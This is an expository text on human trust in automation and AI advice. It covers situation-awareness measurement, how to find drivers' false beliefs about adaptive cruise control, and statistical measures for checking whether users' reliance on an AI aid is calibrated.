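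Distrust can also sustain itself when operators have to use a system to see it succeed. An operator who runs a pump by hand, for example, learns nothing about how well the automatic controller would have run it. With a display that highlights possible targets, the operator can ignore the highlights and still see how often they are right.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how quickly the evidence can disappear. Suppose a system makes a mistake in one operation in 100, and the operator checks every operation. The operator will see one mistake per 100 operations. If an improved version makes one mistake in 1,000 and the operator now checks only one operation in ten, the operator will see one mistake per 10,000. The system has become ten times more reliable, but evidence of its faults has become a hundred times rarer. (This assumes that mistakes go unnoticed unless someone checks.)

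The evidence that trust reduces monitoring is mixed. In experiments by Parasuraman and others, people who had several tasks often missed failures of highly reliable automation, and later experiments produced the same result with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. People whose only task was monitoring caught almost all the failures, so competing demands matter as well as trust. In another experiment, people with a strong general tendency to complacency detected 53.4 per cent of failures, against 18.7 per cent for those with a weak one, the reverse of what the researchers expected. Among the rail signallers, those who monitored most did not differ in trust from those who monitored least. Moray has also argued that monitoring a reliable system less may be a sensible use of limited attention, since each check takes time and seldom finds anything.

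Automation can reduce people's situation awareness even when they don't overtrust it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends a choice, at five levels of control ranging from deciding alone to leaving the decision entirely to the program. The program then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who kept more control lost less awareness. The loss was in Level 2 awareness, meaning that people still perceived the data but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since a person who watches a program decide does not have to work through the problem. This shift could happen even if the person's trust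 in the program is perfectly calibrated.

The effect also depends on which part of the task is automated. In an experiment that Kaber and Endsley described in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems* (1997), 30 students removed coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The study compared ten ways of dividing this work between student and computer. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed full control back to the student three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the situation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by the same researchers, appears to cover the same experiment. Students recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions. But their awareness was higher when the computer chose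 between the options, so automating part of a task does not always reduce it.

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from Endsley's office when she was the service's chief scientist, attributes the loss of awareness to three causes. Operators get too little feedback from displays, have to monitor for long periods although their vigilance can decline within 30 minutes, and process information passively. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) combines this research with work on trust and presents a model of how people oversee autonomous systems. In it, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they must.

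Despite the conundrum, a more reliable system can still be safer overall. If failures fall from ten a year to one, while the share that operators mishandle rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the expected number of mishandled failures falls from two a year to 0.6. But operators are more likely to be unprepared for the one failure that remains. Anyone introducing a very reliable system therefore has to look for users' false beliefs while the system is still working well, rather than wait for failures to reveal them.

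## Finding out what users need to know and what they wrongly believe

To find false beliefs before a failure exposes them, someone introducing a system has to compare what its users believe with what is true. This takes four steps: working out from users' goals what they need to know, establishing the system's real limits, finding out what users believe, and ranking the mismatches by the harm each could do.

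Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a speed that the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. In many cars it may not respond to a vehicle that is already stationary when the radar first picks it up. The radar also picks up signs, bridges and parked cars, so designers make the system ignore many stationary objects to stop it braking for all of them.

### Deriving what users need to know from their goals

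Endsley's method for finding out what users need to know is goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced people about their goals and breaks each main goal into subgoals. For each subgoal, the analyst lists the decisions a person has to make and the information each decision requires, then sorts this information by the three levels of situation awareness.

One subgoal for a driver is to avoid hitting whatever is ahead. With cruise control on, a decision under that subgoal is "Do I need to brake?", and it requires information at each level:

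- **Level 1:** the vehicle ahead, whether it is moving, the car's own speed, and the dashboard symbol for a detected vehicle.
- **Level 2:** whether the system is responding to that vehicle, and whether the gap is closing too fast.
- **Level 3:** whether the car will slow down in time, and what the system will do if the vehicle ahead changes lane.

Because the analysis starts from goals, not existing displays, it can reveal information that drivers need but no display provides. It produces a list of changing facts, which belong to the situation model. To identify what the mental model should contain, the analyst can ask what general knowledge a driver would need to work out each item at Levels 2 and 3. For instance, to judge whether the system is responding to a stopped lorry, a driver has to know that the system may ignore stationary vehicles. The driver doesn't need to know the radar's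 frequency, because no item on the list depends on it.

The analysis depends on how well experts describe their own work. Rouse and Morris (1985) warn in *On Looking into the Black Box* that experts may not be able to put their expertise into words, so the analyst should also watch them work.

### Establishing the system's real limits

Manufacturers' documents are the obvious place to start, but they often warn only that a system "may not" work in some condition, without giving a failure rate. Tests can supply that rate if there are enough of them. Even if a car brakes for a stationary vehicle in all 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be 14 per cent, because a system that fails that often would pass 20 trials in a row about one time in 20.

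Testers should also try the whole system as installed. Testing the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver alone could not have revealed that the autopilot ignored the receiver's invalid-data flags.

### Why nobody can read a mental model directly

After reviewing the methods for identifying mental models, Rouse and Morris concluded that even a combination of methods was unlikely to capture one completely.

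What people say about a system is incomplete evidence of what they know, partly because much of that knowledge is not verbal. Air traffic controllers in one study had difficulty describing their "picture" of the traffic, and Rouse and Morris argue that putting a mental image into words may severely distort it. People may also say what they think the questioner wants to hear. In another study, process control operators said what they would do in certain situations, then did something different.

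Inferring beliefs from behaviour has other weaknesses. A driver who brakes late may have expected the car to brake, but may instead have seen the obstacle late or reacted slowly. Researchers sometimes build a mathematical model of an operator's beliefs and adjust it until it reproduces the operator's performance. A good fit does not prove that the operator holds those beliefs, because many other imperfect models might fit equally well.

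A user may not have one fixed model of a system. People can hold several models of the same system and use them for different tasks, and asking about a model may change it. For example, a driver who has never thought about stationary vehicles will probably start thinking about them when a researcher asks. Rouse and Morris compare this effect to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though they call the comparison a conjecture.

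Rouse and Morris conclude that researchers should aim for results that are useful in design and training, and give up on uncovering the "true" mental model. Such results are enough for calibrating trust, which only requires finding the beliefs that would lead users to rely on the system wrongly.

### Questionnaires, interviews and predictions

A questionnaire can reach thousands of users cheaply, but it covers only the beliefs its author thought of. Its wording can also hint at the answer. For example, users who are asked "Does the system respond to stationary vehicles?" may suspect that it doesn't. If the only choices are yes and no, about half of those who guess will be right.

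Questionnaires can also test the wrong knowledge. Rouse and Morris reviewed training studies in process control, electronics troubleshooting and mathematics, and found that knowing the theory behind a system or task did not necessarily improve performance. A driver could therefore score well on questions about how radar works and still wrongly expect the car to stop for a queue of traffic.

Interviews can reveal beliefs that nobody anticipated, such as the idea that the brake lights of the car ahead trigger the system. But interviews take time, so samples are usually small, and the results depend heavily on what people can put into words. The interviewer also has to interpret the answers. Rouse and Morris caution engineers in particular against assuming that operators think about a system as engineers do.

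Asking users to predict what the system will do in a described case comes closest to how they use a mental model on the road. Cases are most informative in pairs that differ in one respect. For example, the car ahead slows to a halt in one case, and in the other the driver comes round a bend at the same speed and finds a car already stopped. A driver who expects the system to brake in both cases probably believes that it brakes for anything in the lane. A driver who expects it to brake only for the slowing car probably knows that it may not brake for a stopped one. A driver who expects it to brake in neither case may trust it too little.

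Predictions have limits too. The description states that the car is stationary, which a driver in traffic would have to notice unaided. A driver can also predict correctly for the wrong reason, or predict correctly and then behave differently. It makes sense to interview a few users first to learn what they believe, then give many more users pairs of cases to find out how common each belief is.

The answers also depend on when users are asked. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 15 drivers read the adaptive cruise control section of the owner's manual, then drove a set route ten times over two months. Limits they had read about but never encountered on the road disappeared from their mental models. A researcher who questioned them only right after they read the manual would have overestimated what they knew two months later.

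### Freezing the task to test situation awareness

Questions about described cases test general knowledge. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to test what people believe about the situation they are in. Researchers first turn the items from the task analysis into questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains that these must be relevant and clear, with answers that are plainly right or wrong. The researchers then run a simulation, freeze it at moments participants cannot predict, and blank the displays so nobody can look up the answers. Participants answer questions at each level of situation awareness, and the researchers check their answers against the simulator's record.

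Kaber's *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* describes a version built for an MD-11 airliner simulator. It has about 45 questions: 20 at Level 1, 16 at Level 2 and 9 at Level 3. When the simulation freezes, the software hides the flight displays and presents the questions. Once the pilot has answered, the displays return and the flight continues from the same point. Researchers should check each level's score as well as the total, because a pilot who reads every instrument correctly but cannot predict the aircraft's path has a different problem from one who missed the readings.

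Alternatively, researchers can use real-time probes, asking people one question at a time while they work. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay visible and people can put off a question until they are ready. Researchers record how quickly and how accurately people answer, because someone who knows where to look should find the answer sooner.

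Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared these methods across 243 studies. One measure was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had reason to expect, such as between two displays. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended and 85.5 per cent across all 152 SAGAT studies, compared with 64 per cent for SPAM and 73 per cent for other real-time probes. SPAM harmed performance or added to workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, whereas none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT.

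Endsley invented SAGAT and was president of the company that developed the pilots' software, so independent scrutiny of her analysis is important. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) examined an early online version of the analysis. They objected that it averaged only the correlations between awareness and performance that were statistically significant or nearly so, which gave 0.46. The average of all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers was 0.29, which means awareness scores accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in performance instead of 21 per cent.

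This criticism does not affect the sensitivity figures, but it does mean that the scores are a weak basis for predicting who will have an accident, even though they can show what people have misunderstood. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, still recommends SAGAT as best practice, though much of the evidence it cites comes from Endsley's own analyses.

Researchers cannot freeze real traffic, so on the road they may have to use real-time probes. The risk is that a question about the vehicle ahead will make the driver look at it.

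### Why users' ratings of their own awareness can mislead

People's ratings of their own awareness are a poor substitute for a test, though they are easier to collect. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley compared self-ratings with scores from SAGAT and SPAM, and most of the studies found no significant correlation. She attributes this to people rating their confidence and workload instead. Their ratings can also depend on how the task turned out, since people who have just done well may rate their awareness highly even if it was poor.

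Self-ratings are an especially poor way to find wrong mental models. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* would probably have rated his awareness highly at 22:00, because everything he took notice of fitted what he believed.

Confidence is still worth recording beside each answer. A driver who is wrong and certain is probably in more danger than one who is wrong but unsure, because the unsure driver has a reason to be ready to brake. The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness records confidence this way. In one study that used it, people's self-rated awareness correlated positively with their confidence but negatively with their accuracy.

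### Telling a wrong mental model from missing information

A driver who answers a question wrongly while the simulation is paused may misunderstand the system or may have lacked a fact about the situation. These problems need different remedies. A researcher can tell them apart by testing the driver again with all the facts supplied.

Suppose a lorry changes lane in a driving simulator and uncovers a stationary car. The simulation freezes two seconds later, and the researcher asks what is in the lane ahead, whether it is moving, and whether the cruise control is slowing down for it. After the drive, the driver reads a full description of a similar scene and predicts what the system will do. The description has to come afterwards, because it could alert the driver to the limit. Three patterns call for different remedies:

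- **Missing information:** The driver did not notice that the car was stationary, but predicts correctly from the description. A clearer display or a warning would help.
- **Wrong mental model:** The driver saw that the car was stationary, thought the system was braking for it, and makes the same mistake with the description. This driver needs to learn the limit.
- **Knowledge not applied:** The driver made that mistake in the simulator but predicts correctly from the description. A reminder at the right moment would probably do more good than another lesson.

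A driver who misses the stationary car and also gets the description wrong may need both a better display and teaching. The false belief may be why the driver missed the car. Eye tracking can show whether the driver looked at the car, but not how the driver interpreted it.

### Listing the mismatches and ranking them by harm

The list of mismatches should record what users believe as well as what they don't know. Rouse and Morris cite studies in which physics students still believed that a moving object must have a force pushing it, even after college courses taught them otherwise. People may combine a correct fact with an old misconception, especially if everyday experience never contradicts the misconception. A driver told that the system "has limits with stationary vehicles" might still expect it to brake for them, but later than usual.

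The table gives a starting list of adaptive cruise control's limits and the false beliefs drivers might hold about them. The limits vary between cars, and the beliefs are plausible ones to test for, not survey findings.

| True limit or ability | Belief to test for | Awareness affected | Likely reliance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May not respond to a vehicle that is already stationary | It brakes for anything in the lane | Level 2: the driver sees the vehicle but thinks the system is responding to it | Misuse: waits for the car to brake |
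| Can lose the vehicle ahead on a bend | It stays locked on to the vehicle ahead | Level 3: the driver does not expect the car to speed up | Misuse: leaves the speed to the system on winding roads |
| Brakes less hard than the driver can | It can make an emergency stop | Level 3: the driver expects the car to stop in time | Misuse: brakes too late |
| In some cars, can follow a moving vehicle to a halt | It ignores any vehicle that stops | Level 3: the driver expects no braking in a queue | Disuse: switches it off in slow traffic |

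One can rank these mismatches by estimating how many users hold each belief, how often they meet the condition, how often the belief then leads to harm, and how bad the harm is. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 drivers hold the belief in the first row, that each meets a stationary vehicle at speed once every two years, and that 2 per cent of these encounters end in a crash because the driver waited. These drivers would have three crashes a year between them. If 600 drivers hold the belief in the last row, they lose some convenience in queues, but few are likely to be hurt. The first belief should rank higher even though half as many drivers hold it.

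Estimates like these are rough, and the third quantity is usually the hardest to obtain. But even a rough ranking keeps rare, severe failures from being ranked below common annoyances, and it shows which mistaken beliefs can be corrected later. For example, a driver's mistaken belief that the system uses a camera rather than radar matters only if it changes when the driver relies on the system, such as in fog.

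## Testing whether trust is calibrated or only higher

Suppose the makers of a program that reads handwritten forms find that many clerks trust it with faded forms, which it often misreads. They give the clerks a short lesson about this, and the average score on a five-point trust questionnaire rises from 3.4 to 4.1. The scores don't show whether the clerks' trust now matches the program's accuracy better, because the questionnaire doesn't measure accuracy. Clerks could give the same answers about a program that is right 99 per cent of the time and one that is right 60 per cent of the time. A fall in the score would be just as hard to interpret.

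Researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire score alone whether trust is calibrated, even if they know the program's accuracy. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller point out in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (2023) that trust and capability lie on different scales, so researchers cannot compare them directly. A clerk who rates her trust in a program at 4.1 out of 5 does not necessarily expect it to be right 82 per cent of the time, and the questionnaire gives no correct score for a program that is 80 per cent accurate. To measure calibration, researchers have to ask about trust in the same units as performance, or observe what users do with right and wrong advice.

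### Calibration error

*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) describes calibration as the accuracy of a trust judgement, or how closely a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. A researcher can measure this by asking, "Of the next 100 forms, how many will the program read correctly?" and comparing the answer with the actual number.

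calibration error = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

A clerk who estimates that the program gets 90 right when it gets 80 right has an error of +10 points, which is overtrust. A negative error is undertrust.

An average error of zero can hide large errors. The clerk in the earlier example, who expected the program to be as accurate on every form as it was overall, had an average error of zero, but the clerk's estimates were 9 points too low for clear forms and 36 points too high for faded ones. Researchers should therefore calculate the error separately for each kind of case, then average the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs. With four clear forms to every faded one, this clerk's average error is 14.4 points.

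An estimate of a system's accuracy is a belief about its performance, which is only part of trust. However, participants in a skin-lesion study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), could hardly separate that belief from trust when they rated individual cases. Users may also estimate accuracy correctly but be unable to tell the system's good advice from its bad, so researchers need to examine users' decisions too.

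### Discrimination in 100 decisions

Discrimination is how much more often a user follows a system when it is right than when it is wrong:

discrimination = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

The measure is 1 for a user who follows all of the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice, and 0 for a user who follows both equally often.

Suppose a user makes 100 yes/no decisions with an aid that is right in 80 of them. Rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer, so the user answers correctly by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. The table compares five ways of using the aid.

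| How the user treats the advice | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70% regardless | 56 | 6 | 62 | 0 |
| Follows 80% regardless | 64 | 4 | 68 | 0 |
| Follows 90% regardless | 72 | 2 | 74 | 0 |
| Always follows | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Follows 85% of right advice and 35% of wrong | 68 | 13 | 81 | 0.50 |

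Higher accuracy does not prove that users' trust is calibrated. If a sales talk persuades users to follow 90 per cent of the advice instead of 70, they will get 12 more answers right, but they will be no better at recognising the aid's mistakes and will accept 18 of its 20 wrong answers instead of 14. When users follow advice regardless of whether it is right, each ten-point rise in the percentage they follow adds six correct answers, because the aid is usually right.

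Following an aid as often as it is right does not show that a user's trust is calibrated. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time, a user who follows a random 80 per cent of its advice will look perfectly calibrated. But this user gets only 68 out of 100 answers right, 12 fewer than by always following the aid, because they reject right and wrong advice at the same rate. Someone who believes that the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, but cannot tell when, should follow it every time if all mistakes are equally serious.

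The last user rejects 13 wrong answers but also 12 right ones, so they are correct only once more than someone who always follows the system. Discrimination is worth more when some mistakes are worse than others. If accepting a wrong answer costs £5 and rejecting a right one costs £1, always following costs £100 and always rejecting costs £80, while this user loses £47.

### Sensitivity and bias

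The difference between the rates at which a user follows right and wrong advice can understate discrimination when both rates are very high or very low. The difference is 0.10 for a user who follows 99 per cent of right advice and 89 per cent of wrong advice, and also for one who follows 55 and 45 per cent. But the first user rejects wrong advice 11 times as often as right advice, and the second only about 1.2 times as often.

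Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people pick out a signal from noise, corrects for this. It assumes that right and wrong advice both vary in how convincing they seem to the user, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the theory to people working with automated aids, defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The user follows any advice that seems convincing enough to pass a threshold. Bias, written c, describes where that threshold lies.

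If H is the share of right advice that the user follows and F is the share of wrong advice, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.35) is −0.385. The last user in the table has a sensitivity of about 1.42 and a bias of −0.33. A negative bias means that the user leans towards following. The users who follow 70 and 90 per cent regardless both have a sensitivity of zero, but their biases are −0.52 and −1.28, so the sales talk changed only their bias.

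Users with the same accuracy can have different biases. If an aid gives the right advice in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, someone who follows 85 per cent of the right advice and 35 per cent of the wrong advice gets 81 answers right. Someone who follows 90 per cent of the right advice and 55 per cent of the wrong advice also gets 81 right, but accepts 11 wrong answers instead of 7, which could matter a great deal in a hospital. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this argument about decision aids generally. Evaluations that report only accuracy and agreement miss changes in how much evidence people require before deciding, and the study found that expertise did not protect people from such changes.

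The formulas fail when a user follows all or none of one kind of advice, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number followed and 1 to the number of cases for each kind of advice. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in testing whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. But the corrected score depends on the number of cases. If a user follows 68 of 80 pieces of right advice and no wrong advice, the corrected sensitivity is about 3.0 when the aid made 20 mistakes and about 2.3 when it made four.

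### Separating knowledge of the aid from skill at the task

A person can score well on discrimination while ignoring the aid. Suppose someone doing a yes/no task answers without looking at the advice and is right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the aid is right. They will agree with 75 per cent of the right advice and 25 per cent of the wrong advice, because with only two possible answers they agree with wrong advice whenever they are wrong themselves. Their discrimination is 0.50, the same as the best user's in the table, but it reflects only skill at the task.

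Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the user's own answer before showing the advice, then looking only at disagreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these into four outcomes. When the user was wrong and the AI is right, the user either switches correctly or wrongly stays put. When the user was right and the AI is wrong, the user either correctly stays put or switches and so over-relies. Two rates summarise the outcomes:

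relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. People switched to its answer in 34 per cent of cases when it correctly disagreed with them and in 20 per cent when it wrongly disagreed, a difference of only 14 percentage points. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also used the advice too little.

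They compared this arrangement with another in which a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of disagreements when the AI was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong. That difference of 0.18 is only slightly larger than in the first arrangement, yet the second was more accurate in all ten datasets. Most of the gain came from siding more often with an AI that was usually right. Accuracy can therefore rise with little improvement in discrimination, in real data as well as in an invented example.

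Recording a first answer commits people to it, so they may rely on advice less than they would at work, where the advice may be the first thing they see.

### What a sound test needs

A test of whether a correction calibrates trust has five main requirements:

- The system's capability must vary, and users must have some way of telling when. If the form-reading program failed on one form in five at random, even a perfect lesson could not help clerks discriminate. The test should include both clear and faded forms.
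- The system must make enough errors. If a user follows 7 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, the user's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 18 and 57 per cent. With 2 of 5, the range is about 12 to 77 per cent. Testing many users gives a better estimate of the group's average, but not of any one person's rate. Researchers may have to include more errors than users would normally meet, in which case they should not treat the accuracy they measure as the accuracy to expect at work.
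- Researchers must measure trust or reliance case by case. A single rating at the end cannot show whether trust was lower for the faded forms, and it may mostly reflect the last few cases.
- There must be a control group, with users assigned to groups at random, because people also learn from practice. A second comparison group could receive only a general warning that the program makes mistakes. Such a warning might lower trust in all forms equally. If clerks who learn about faded forms discriminate better than those who receive the general warning, the specific knowledge probably made the difference.
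- Some tests must come later, and some must use new kinds of case. The drivers who forgot limits they had read about in the manual would have done better on the first day than two months later. A new case, such as a form in pale ink, can show whether clerks have learned that the program needs contrast or have only memorised the word "faded".

Researchers should also test the clerks' mental models before and after the lesson. If discrimination improves but the clerks' predictions of what the program will do stay the same, something other than a better mental model may explain the improvement.

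These requirements can conflict. Giving users the right answer after every case makes the stakes clear and keeps them interested, but it also teaches them about the system, so the control group may catch up. One solution is to give feedback during practice and withhold it during the test.

### What researchers measure in practice

Reviews show that few studies come close to this standard. Wischnewski and colleagues screened more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do, excluding those that aimed only to raise or lower trust. Only two of the 96 concerned medicine, because many medical studies had tried to increase trust regardless of the system's capabilities.

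The most common measure in the 96 papers was relative. Researchers gave people two systems and regarded trust as calibrated if people trusted the more reliable one more. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this measure cannot reveal overtrust or undertrust. Suppose one system is right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and people expect 95 and 85 per cent respectively. They rank the systems correctly but overestimate the worse one by 25 percentage points.

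Other studies calculated the correlation between trust and reliability. This uses more of the data but has a similar weakness. If three systems are right 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time and a user expects 90, 95 and 100 per cent, the correlation is perfect even though the user overtrusts all three. The user also has poor resolution, because their estimates span 10 points while the systems' accuracy spans 20.

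Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid, earning credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could calculate from the aid's reliability that leaving it 18 images was too many and 10 too few. This comparison identifies overreliance and underreliance, but people may hand over images to save themselves work as well as out of trust. The number of images handed over also doesn't show whether people handed over the right ones. The method is harder to apply to systems that do a whole task, such as a self-driving car, because researchers can observe little except when people take over.

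None of the 96 papers reported a field study. People in a laboratory usually have less to lose than people at work, and trust matters only when they have something to lose. Some experimenters make up for this by paying participants for good performance.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. Nearly 40 per cent relied on people's reports of their trust, about 26 per cent on behaviour, and nearly 20 per cent on both. The rest had no user study that measured appropriate trust. Mehrotra and colleagues criticise researchers who matched ratings to a system whose reliability never changed, because the ratings may reflect other things, such as a robot's appearance. A third of the studies measured trust only once, so they could not show how it changed with experience.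 Some papers defined appropriate trust as a belief and others as a pattern of behaviour, so two studies that both report success may have measured different things.

More recent studies have measured behaviour more carefully. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for studies of AI advice published since 2018 and found 22 that objectively measured whether reliance was appropriate. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, how often people agreed with the AI, or how often they switched to its answer, because these measures don't show whether people followed the right advice. Twenty of the 22 recorded people's own answers before showing the advice, and about ten reported relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

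Even in this selected group, 13 studies measured how often people accepted wrong advice, but only eight measured how often they rejected right advice. If a study measures only the first, general distrust can look like success. In the 100-case example, a user who goes from following 90 per cent of the advice to following 50 per cent, regardless of whether it is right, will accept 10 wrong answers instead of 18, but will also reject 40 right answers instead of 8 and be correct 50 times instead of 74.

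Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, about a third simulated the AI, and most looked at single interactions rather than reliance over time. Nearly all used tasks with fixed right answers. These methods are harder to apply when a system drafts a report or a plan, because a user may accept one paragraph, rewrite another and never learn whether a third was right.

### Asking users whether their trust is calibrated

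An easier method is to ask users to judge their own calibration. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, mostly aged 20 to 30. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. The survey measured calibration with three statements about whether the user's trust matched the system's performance and whether the user could judge when to trust it. One read, "I rely on the system appropriately."

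Users who trusted their system more also thought their trust was better calibrated, with a coefficient of 0.631 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Those who thought their trust was better calibrated also said they relied on the system more (0.600). The second association may be inflated because the measure of calibration includes a statement about relying appropriately.

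The survey did not measure how well any of the systems performed or record which system each person had chosen. Rehman therefore treats the scores as perceived calibration, and warns that people who trust a system too much may feel confident that their trust is justified. Another reason to suspect this is that more trust improves calibration only for people who trust too little. If the scores reflected actual calibration, a strong positive association between trust and calibration across all users would be surprising unless most of them undertrusted their systems.

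Self-assessed calibration has the same weakness as self-rated situation awareness, because people who are wrong about a system do not know it. It may still help explain behaviour, since someone who feels well calibrated has little reason to check. But it cannot show that a correction worked, because a lesson that made users more confident without teaching them anything could raise both their trust and their self-assessed calibration.

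### The objection that trust is the wrong target

Some researchers argue that calibrated trust is too narrow a goal, so better measurement would not be enough. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance and the hiker relied on it, so the usual measures would count this as appropriate reliance. But they leave out the more important questions of whether the shorter path was the better one, and whether the hiker should have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

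Benk and Sokol base their argument on decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the options and possible outcomes and can in principle find out the probabilities, whereas in a large-world problem some of the options, outcomes or even goals are unknown. Calibration requires a standard for judging whether advice is right, and large-world problems often have none. Where a standard does exist, it may shift, because an AI can change what its user wants. Relying on an AI is only one way of handling uncertainty, but Benk and Sokol think researchers have often treated it as the whole decision. They want AI tools to help people work out their goals and options as well as choose between them.

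Benk and Sokol argue that a better mathematical definition of calibration is not enough. A 2024 framework by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, for example, measures reliance against the best decisions a rational person could make with the same information. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once someone has settled what the options are and how much each outcome is worth, which is the hard part of a large-world problem.

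A better reply is that the hiker's trust was badly calibrated after all, because it extended from a question the tool could answer to one it could not. The tool was reliable about distance but took no account of shelter. A hiker whose mental model included this limit could have trusted the tool about the length of the path and looked elsewhere for advice about the storm. Large decisions usually contain smaller questions with checkable answers, and people need to know which of these a system can answer before they can decide how to use it. This reply is compatible with Benk and Sokol's position, since they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

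Calibration cannot always be tested by comparing the user's estimate of a system's accuracy with its actual accuracy. If someone asks an AI whether to change careers, there may be no correct answer to score the advice against, and the conversation may change what the user wants from a career. A researcher could still test whether the user recognises false statements about salaries or training, but a good score would not show that the user was right to take the advice.

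## Teaching users the system's limits before they use it

Someone who knows what users wrongly believe about a system can try to correct those beliefs before the users start work, when they have no habits to unlearn. But even an accurate introduction can raise trust in a system that doesn't deserve it.

The table lists five ways to teach users a system's limits, with examples for the program that correctly reads 95 per cent of clear forms and 50 per cent of faded ones.

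| Kind of teaching | What the clerks receive | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General accuracy figure | "The program reads 86 per cent of forms correctly." | Decide whether the program is worth using |
| List of limits | "The program may misread forms that are faded, torn or folded." | Be wary of these forms, if they remember the list |
| Examples of success and failure | A clear form that the program read correctly and a faded one that it misread | Infer that fading matters, or pick on some other difference between the two forms |
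| Practice with feedback | 40 forms, where the clerk guesses whether the program read each one correctly, then sees the answer | Find out where the program fails and learn to spot such forms |
| Rule for overriding | "If the ink is paler than this sample, type the form in yourself." | Act correctly without knowing the reason |

A clerk who knows only the program's overall accuracy cannot tell which forms to check. In a batch of 80 clear and 20 faded forms, the program will misread about 4 of the clear ones and 10 of the faded ones. If the clerk has time to check only 20 forms, they will find about 3 of the 14 mistakes by picking forms at random, or about 10 by checking the faded ones.

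### Telling users how accurate the system is

A general accuracy figure is most useful to people who also know how accurate they are themselves. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth following for someone who would be right 65 per cent of the time alone, but not for someone who would be right 90 per cent. In three experiments, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (*Adapting to the algorithm*, 2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback on their own performance. They found that comparing the algorithm's performance with one's own encouraged people to rely on it selectively.

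The accuracy figure may achieve little without such a comparison. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people judged, with an AI's advice, whether two photographs showed the same face. Telling them the AI's accuracy did not help, and overall the people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone. Liang and colleagues' results may differ because they deliberately taught people about their own skill, but this is only a guess, since the tasks also differed.

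Even with the comparison, a single figure for a whole task can only help people decide how much to use the aid on that task. To tell its right answers from its wrong ones, they need information that varies from case to case.

### How a true explanation can raise trust too far

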